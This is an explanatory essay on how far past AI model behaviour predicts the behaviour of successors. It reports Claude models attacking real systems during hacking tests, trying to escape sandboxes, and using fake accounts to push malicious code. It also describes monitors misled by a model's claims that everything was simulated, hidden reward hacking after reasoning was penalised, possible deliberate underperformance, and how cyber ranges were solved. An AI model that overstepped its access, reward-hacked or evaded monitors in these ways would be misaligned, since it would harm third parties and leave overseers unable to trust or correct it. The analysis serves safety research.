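Anthropic's February monitoring figures covered its employees' use of Claude for programming. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on containing and monitoring models had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The probability of detecting a fault that appeared only in an outside partner's tests was therefore low, however closely Anthropic watched its own programmers' sessions.

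### Whether the models thought it was a simulation

Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Substantial evidence supports this view. The prompts described the models' surroundings as simulated, the task was to break into systems, and nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. Realistic details are common in such exercises, so they were weak evidence that a target was real. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and the company later found that one set of these would have blocked all three incidents it had studied closely. None of the models tried to hide what it had done.

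But the explanation does not fit every case. Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. The January version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. It mostly treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and it raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, because the claim was based only on their written reasoning. Researchers had since shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly read only about 1% that way during the run.

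The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added evidence that the environment was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. It reliably gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

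In July, Anthropic had also cautiously described the three models' behaviour as "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", because the oldest had carried on after recognising a real target while the newest had stopped. The company acknowledged that three cases were very few. When researchers replayed the newest model's run from the moment it recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

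### What the older models would have predicted

Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents and ran eight models through them. In one, the model faced a hacking exercise it could not solve within the rules. In another, it was assigned ordinary coding work it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during coding work |
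|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone who knew only the first four results for the hacking exercise would probably have predicted a rate between 20% and 40% for Mythos 5, and been wrong by a factor of two or more. But nobody could have made that forecast, because Anthropic had never run such a test before the incidents. The percentages probably overstate the rate in ordinary use, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

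A measure of biased reasoning would have suggested the opposite. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 but worse than Mythos Preview. Whether Mythos 5 continued its predecessors' record or broke with it therefore depends on the behaviour measured.

Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it identified a decision it now considers a mistake. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that taught it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another version without them. Staff found the second version much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but still comparable to those of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic released this version. Comparing it with its predecessor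 had therefore given no clear warning about a model that later stood out as unusually reckless.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident with Mythos 5. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration mistake can't explain what happened. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

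The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being evaluated. Anthropic's simulations cannot settle this, because in them Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. If the newer models behave better because they can tell they are being evaluated, their better scores are poor evidence of how they behave in real use.

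### The August version of the argument

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, after disclosing the first three incidents but before disclosing the fourth. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic took some account of later events, but it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's test. The report assessed Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2.

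In February Anthropic had written about coherent misaligned goals, and it now classified misalignment in other ways as well. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. It is known if there is reason to think it exists, and severe if it could contribute to one of the catastrophes Anthropic considers. The intrusions went from unknown to known misbehaviour in July, although the models had not changed.

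The argument from past models appears as Claim 3.1, one of four supports for Claim 3, which holds that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Anthropic trained its earlier, less capable models in ways similar to Mythos 5 and Model 2, so the newer models should behave similarly.
2. Anthropic would have detected severe pervasive misalignment in the earlier models.
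3. It has not seen any.

The second step depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", because a clean record means little if the models could hide their faults. Claim 1 concerns the latest models, but it can support a conclusion about older ones, since weaker models probably also lacked any skill that Mythos 5 lacks. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

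The evidence for Claim 1 is that models do badly when researchers test whether they can reason without writing their thoughts down, keep a plan out of their chain of thought, disguise their actions, or misbehave only on selected occasions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and perform badly on purpose, so the evidence partly assumes what it is meant to establish. Evidence from tools that read a model's internal activity reduces this problem but does not remove it.

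The incidents also show that the second step of Claim 3.1 can fail even when Claim 1 is true. Claim 1 rules out models that deliberately evade oversight, but a fault can also go unnoticed when no model is hiding anything. Nobody had read the January transcript, and reading transcripts would not always have been enough. When Anthropic ran part of the monitoring system described in the August report on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

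Anthropic lists as a limitation that "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Claim 3.1, like the February argument, depends on covert ability growing gradually, so a sudden gain would defeat it. The results for Mythos 5 show that a propensity can jump from one model to the next. But scale alone does not explain that jump, because Mythos 5.1 is more capable and behaved much better.

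Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" to "low". It still thought its claims, taken together, supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. For example, the attack on Hugging Face had made it less confident about what it could conclude from experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

### Reviews by Mowshowitz and METR

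The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) questioned most directly whether Anthropic would notice signs of trouble. Anthropic's case depends on seeing such signs in its logs, yet the company overlooked three intrusions until events at OpenAI prompted a search. "So, are you sure you would notice?" he asked. He overstated the facts by writing that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which is the number of runs Anthropic reviewed, but his objection does not depend on that figure.

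Mowshowitz also doubted that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. The triggering context might be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a position from which it could gain a great deal, in which case a record of good behaviour elsewhere would not be reassuring. He rejected Anthropic's Claim 6, that it is "somewhat likely" the company would limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He replied that if such misalignment exists, people have already failed to detect it, so they are unlikely to have limited its effects.

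He still agreed with Claim 3 under Anthropic's definitions, provided that Model 2 resembles other Claude models, because he thought people would probably know about a fault that showed up almost everywhere. He also agreed with the "low" rating. He would have wanted that rating even if he had accepted every claim, because the whole way of modelling the risk might be wrong.

METR's review of the misalignment section followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review relatively lightweight and say it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents METR as questioning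 the report's methodology. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its premises, but they can't check the premise in doubt, which is a factual claim about what Anthropic would have noticed. In February, METR likewise could not discover the January intrusion from the documents it received.

### Coherent misalignment or a failure to notice

Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other models or tried to evade oversight. It considers the behaviour a more severe form of faults it had already described, not a new kind of misalignment. That reading is reasonable, because a model with a coherent hidden goal would gain little by attacking strangers for a test score.

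Some of the findings fit it less well. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said that no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, an interpretability tool described its internal activity as indicating that something was real. Such tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak. Mythos 5 was also reckless outside hacking tasks, trying to leave its sandbox in 59% of the runs that involved ordinary coding work.

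Flawed training can also produce something closer to a coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that allowed cheating. That model strongly pursued high scores and carried out a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models carried out the attack. But ordinary training had such flaws too. When Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. The ordinary models differ from the deliberately corrupted one partly in how much flawed training they received, and nobody knows how much would produce the same behaviour. METR had already complained that Anthropic never stated what misbehaviour would count as evidence of coherent misaligned goals, so there is no agreed standard for judging the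 incidents.

On balance, the incidents are weak evidence that Claude models have such goals and much stronger evidence that Anthropic could miss serious misbehaviour. A lower chance of detection also makes a clean record weaker evidence that the models lack such goals. This weakens the record most for faults confined to places where nobody looks, and should weaken it less for a fault that appears everywhere, because that fault would have had to escape notice in millions of ordinary sessions as well as in a partner's tests.

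Anthropic has since added monitors that can halt a test in progress. In September it announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, with an initial term of eight weeks. METR can question Anthropic's staff and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it may find faults that Anthropic's own searches missed.

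## Behavioural tests and reasoning monitors that depend on the model

Anthropic missed the January intrusion because nobody had read the transcript. Two of the main safety methods can also fail in a way that reading more transcripts won't fix, because each depends on a property of the model. Behavioural tests record what a model does in an invented situation, and they are reliable only if it would do the same in real use. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought are reliable only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Either property can change between model generations even if the method stays the same.

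### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to run a model through a set of tests and report the share of transcripts in which its reasoning or answers include a remark that the situation looks like a test. This method misses any evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put in writing.

Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activity produced by some texts from tests and others from real use. If the probe then sorts new texts correctly, the activity contains information that separates the two kinds. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned an incidental difference, such as that test prompts tend to be longer.

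Researchers use steering to check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They find a pattern of activity in the model that accompanies being tested, then strengthen or suppress it while the model works. If the model misbehaves more often with the pattern suppressed, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, either recognition made no difference or the researchers suppressed the wrong pattern.

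All these measures depend on the tests as well as the model. Clumsy tests are easy to recognise, so a newer model may have a higher rate only because the developer wrote less convincing scenarios. A fair comparison requires giving both generations the same tests.

### Awareness in successive models

Models' awareness of being tested has been a growing concern since 2025. That October, Schulz (2025) noted in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that recent models were increasingly aware of being tested. By April 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview could probably tell when it was in one of the company's secret-keeping tests. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

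A model's awareness of being tested is only loosely linked to its capability. Awareness plausibly grows with capability, since spotting a test takes knowledge and inference, but Anthropic excluded Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, from its pilot report solely because of the model's awareness.

Training may be part of the explanation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that developers might make a model more aware of being tested by training it on honeypots (invented chances to misbehave) or on similar examples. If the same process generates the training examples and the tests, and real use looks different from both, the model can learn to distinguish tests from real use. A developer trying to improve the model's behaviour could raise its awareness by accident.

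### What a good score is worth

A model that knows it is being tested can pass either because it behaves well in general or because it behaves well only in tests, and the score does not distinguish the two.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that a faulty model fails a set of tests 90% of the time when it mistakes them for real use. By Bayes' theorem, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to 1.1%. Now suppose its successor also has a 10% chance of a fault but, if faulty, would recognise the tests 80% of the time and then behave perfectly. A faulty successor would fail only 18% of the time, so a pass would lower the chance of a fault only to 8.4%. The same test result is therefore much weaker evidence that the successor has no serious fault.

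Anthropic's August report holds that awareness of being tested only partially undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz replied that it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The calculation above supports this objection because it depends on how a faulty model would behave when it recognised a test. Finding little change after suppressing awareness in an ordinary model is good news about that model if it is representative, but a model with faults to hide would have a reason to react differently.

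Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in simulations they had recognised as fake, and they might have held back in a real system. But the models in the actual cyber incidents mostly mistook real systems for part of an exercise, so it is not safe to dismiss harm that a model does when it believes the setting is fake.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, by repeating them while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, or by keeping them away from training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept public test sets that it used to assess alignment out of its training data, and built no close copies of its alignment tests for training. When it added exercises to correct the model's reckless behaviour, it made them unlike its tests so that a better score would be evidence of general improvement.

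The most direct remedy is to look at the model's real work, where there is no test to recognise. Anthropic found the worst behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview in such work. However, real work offers few chances to observe rare situations, and any harm the model does there is real.

These precautions were not enough for Mythos 5. In September Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test that imitates the incidents, in which the model gets a misconfigured hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the rules. The test should catch the same fault in a successor, provided the successor does not recognise the test.

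### Why reading the chain of thought works

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a plan before the model acts on it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using one language model to watch another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks. The monitor could be far more effective when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be a weaker model, GPT-4o, which matters to anyone who wants to supervise a new model with an older one they trust.

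A model's written reasoning does not fully show how it reaches its answers. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning is complete and accurate, because studies have found models leaving out unflattering information. The reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as happened when Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything was simulated.

Schulz explains that monitoring can still work when a model needs its written reasoning to solve a problem. If the model could have reached the same answer without the text, the text may be a justification after the fact. On harder problems, the model needs the text to carry intermediate results from one step to the next, much as a person needs paper for long division. Schulz cites research that found models reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text in this way.

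To make a safety case based on monitoring, the developer must therefore show first that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would detect any written reasoning that led towards one. The argument still holds if the written reasoning contains irrelevant remarks or omits harmless thoughts.

The second part depends on how the developer trained the model. In reinforcement learning, developers ordinarily reward only the final answer, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model can get a higher reward by taking a shortcut and leaving it out of the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the method may be fragile for this sort of reason, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

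### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run where this happened. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. The paper uses this case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

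Anyone who judged this run by the reasoning alone would have seen steady improvement while the behaviour got worse, so the monitor's record would have looked best when the monitor was least reliable. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features of the solutions, the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although this compares only two runs. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ in a full-scale model. At the end of the affected run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

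### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic has made a similar mistake several times in models it did release. In 2025, METR's questions about Opus 4 led to the discovery of pressure on its written reasoning. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such pressure. A technical error later exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the scoring in under 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The separate error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

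The problem continued in the next generation. According to a news story carried by Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic estimated in August that reasoning had leaked into the reward calculations for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in at least 2.7% of episodes. The company aims to bring this below 0.1% with new controls.

The software that scored Anthropic's models could see their reasoning, but nobody has shown how far it rewarded them for hiding anything, so we can't assume Google's figures apply to these models. Anthropic's risk reports relied little on reading the chain of thought, so the scoring software's access to that reasoning does limited damage to their conclusions.

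Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the scoring software received would probably have caught the larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, 100 random samples would include at least one affected episode about 99.98% of the time. For the earlier error, the chance would be below 1%, so a developer needs a different check for rare exposures. One proposal is to alter the reasoning in many episodes, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes.

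Such an accident can also affect later models. Early in training, Anthropic trains new models on transcripts from earlier ones, which were themselves trained on transcripts from still earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A new model could therefore inherit a habit of omitting things from its reasoning even if its own training were faultless. Similarity between generations usually supports predicting a method's reliability from its record, but in this case the similarity would include the fault.

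The accidents may not be the main influence on what Claude models write in their reasoning. Redwood's post includes a guess that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, mostly because Claude does not separate its private reasoning sharply from its answers. Training that shapes the answers therefore probably shapes the reasoning too. If that is right, a developer could fix every scoring error and still train its models to write more guardedly.

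### How much models can do without writing it down

A model that has learned to leave things out of its written reasoning may still need written reasoning to do a hard task. Redwood Research thinks that training on the reasoning mostly changes what a model writes when it has a choice, and does less to help it think without writing. If so, the monitor would fail first on tasks easy enough for the model to do without written reasoning.

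To find out how much protection remains, researchers compare a model's performance with and without its reasoning. One measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's time horizon on mathematics was "much higher" with written reasoning than without, but its public report gives neither figure. The model's performance in software engineering also improved with more computation for reasoning.

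Anthropic also tested whether the wording of the model's reasoning carried information that a reader could not see. It replaced the reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. If the wording had carried such information, the paraphrase should have destroyed it and lowered the scores, but the model did just as well.

In a third group of tests, the model must keep something secret while it works. In SHADE-Arena transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic called this "a modest but notable change" in the model's ability to control what it writes.

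This evidence covers only some kinds of work. Anthropic has no broad assessment of which dangerous tasks a model could manage without extended reasoning, and it acknowledges that subtly underperforming may not require much reasoning. Schulz explains that the measurements can be wrong in both directions. A model may work through the problem in its answer instead of its reasoning, which overstates what it can do without extended reasoning, or it may perform badly on purpose, which understates it. A model that recognises the test has more opportunity to underperform deliberately, so evaluation awareness can also undermine the evidence for the monitor.

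Some changes in reliability go unnoticed because nobody can measure them yet. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when it came out, because no benchmark for that ability existed. Cheng adds that Gemini models in general, even weak ones, have more of this control than OpenAI's models, a difference that a capability score would not have revealed.

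A developer can also change how the network reasons. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes press reports from September, OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual written sequence. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports safety researchers as saying that Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI's earlier models had a good reputation for being monitorable, and Redwood had praised the company for apparently keeping their reasoning free of training pressure. That record is little help in judging how well monitoring will work on a successor that may not need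 to write out so much of its reasoning.

### Gradual decline and sudden breaks

Behavioural tests may lose value as models become more capable, because better reasoners are generally better at noticing that a scenario is artificial. The decline may not be smooth, and Haiku 4.5 shows that it doesn't follow capability exactly. Still, a developer that sees a jump in capability has reason to distrust its old tests, and can remeasure the model's awareness of being tested before relying on them.

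Chain-of-thought monitoring can become less reliable as capability grows as well, since a stronger model can do more without writing out its reasoning. But a change in training can also break an unchanged monitor between two equally capable models. That failure can't be predicted from benchmark scores, and the newer model's reasoning may look cleaner than before.

Anthropic's conditions for arguing from past models require similar training as well as similar capability. They can cover this danger only if the developer knows how each model was actually trained. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without knowing about the error that it later found in Mythos Preview. Before relying on a monitor's record, a developer therefore needs to check what the scoring software actually received in each training run, rather than assume the run went as designed.

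## Capability tests that every earlier model had failed

A developer has less need of behavioural tests and reasoning monitors if its model is too weak to do serious harm. Most releases of leading models before 2026 rested on this inability argument. It was already under strain in 2025, when Bowman's team at Anthropic judged it too weak to stand alone for Claude Opus 4. The argument has two premises:

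1. Any model able to cause the harm could complete a certain task.
2. Testers tried hard to get this model to complete the task, and it failed.

Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

Developers can repeat the test on each new model, so the argument doesn't have to rely on results from past models. The record matters when people use it to predict how long a test will stay hard, or how soon they will need safeguards that work on a model with the dangerous skill.

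### Why a row of failures gives little warning

Each model tends to be stronger than the last, and every model below the capability threshold for a task fails it. We would therefore expect to see five failures in a row whether the threshold is one generation away or ten. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the sixth model also fails at 6/7, but it doesn't take the order of the models into account, so it misses the trend of increasing strength.

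Long tasks make this worse. Suppose that an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps, and that a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. (Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration.)

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If testers gave ten attempts each to a model at 80% and a model at 90%, they would have about a 70% chance of seeing no success from either. The next model, at 98%, would succeed more often than not.

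Premise 2 also depends on how hard the testers tried. A model that fails all ten of its attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. More computation can turn a failure into a success. A model might also fail on purpose, which Anthropic could not rule out in one of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not complete the task in that many attempts, with those tools and that much computation.

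The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on capture-the-flag hacking challenges since 2023. Before April 2025, no model could complete the challenges that AISI rates as expert level. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

### The UK's simulated company networks

Capture-the-flag challenges test single skills, but a real intruder has to combine many of them. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

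The range had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell from this result whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it planned to build harder ones.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path built in for models to find. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows domains for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model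 starts on a machine with network access but no valid account. It is told only its objective, which is to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research domain.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done this in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the run counts, times and costs:

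| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this range, which puts its success rate there above roughly 78%, with 95% confidence. One of the runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

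*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several test conditions that helped the models, taken from AISI's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. No human or AI defender responded to the attack. AISI had disabled one set of Windows protections because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and tidy, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

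A misconfigured router also let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. It could then reach the protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, so the runs provide little evidence about whether the models could have got past those machines. But the error is a poor explanation for the gap between the models, assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router and still made no progress.

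Other limits of the test put the models at a disadvantage. AISI expects that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen on any earlier range. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

By then, OpenAI had stopped relying on these models being unable to carry out dangerous attacks. Its safety framework rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level, and it scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls to match. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that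 rating for both models. Once a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the case for safety depends on safeguards and the model's behaviour, and showing that these are reliable is harder than showing that a model failed a test.

### Whether earlier models had given warning

Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack in The Last Ones, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Before April 2026, every model's count of finished attacks was zero, which hid the fact that one model was completing half the steps. AISI can score partial progress because it planned the attack route itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group the 32 steps, and a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per run. Mythos Preview was still making progress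 when it reached that limit.

Still, the remaining failures poorly predicted later results, even within one model generation. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come first. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of the same model then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and doubled its successes on The Last Ones.

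Zero Energy has no planted chain of steps along which to measure how far a failed attempt got. The best warning came from other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the same two generations on tests where the older model had partly succeeded:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new flaws in real systems, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
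| The same, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| The same, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| The same, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had some ability, so its failures on Zero Energy were weak evidence that the next model would fail. But someone who saw only Sol's results could hardly have predicted the next model's perfect record there either. The success rate on attack scenarios roughly doubled between the two models, while on Zero Energy it rose from zero to 100% of completed runs. Sol also scored slightly higher on "Hard" than on "Easy", which suggests that human labels of difficulty are an unreliable guide to which tasks a model will manage next. Even AISI, which knew its own range better than anyone, was surprised. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

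Developers also can't assume that a model will gain hacking skills only if they train it for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly arise as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

These results bear on an old dispute about emergence, the sudden appearance of new abilities as models grow. One side points to tasks on which scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply. The other replies that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of the suddenness, and that many of the jumps become gradual increases when partial credit is given. The results on The Last Ones fit both descriptions, since finished attacks rose from none to 3 in 10 while completed steps rose from 16 to 22. The dispute is now largely about measurement. Lewis (2026),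 in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale can show how big a gain in capability is, which would leave no neutral way to decide whether a gain was sudden. Both ways of scoring are useful for safety, because finished attacks do the harm and partial progress might give warning of them.

### Extrapolating the trend

Forecasters can fit a line to past results and extend it, rather than assume that the next model will fail like the earlier ones. This method uses the order of the results, which Laplace's rule ignores. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI applies it to the time horizon, here the length of the hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

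In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times, so three more months of data roughly doubled a forecast for the end of 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend. The research group Epoch AI combined several hacking benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

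An extrapolation is still better than a record of failures, because it predicts that a model will cross the threshold and roughly when. But it is least reliable when capability jumps, and a developer with a borderline model most needs to know whether a jump has happened.

Evaluators also rely on the trend when their tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find a quick upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

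METR had too few hard tasks to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, because the test results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, as was a little extra information from Anthropic. This judgment relies on earlier models having been far enough below that level that an ordinary advance would probably not reach it. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from the developer.

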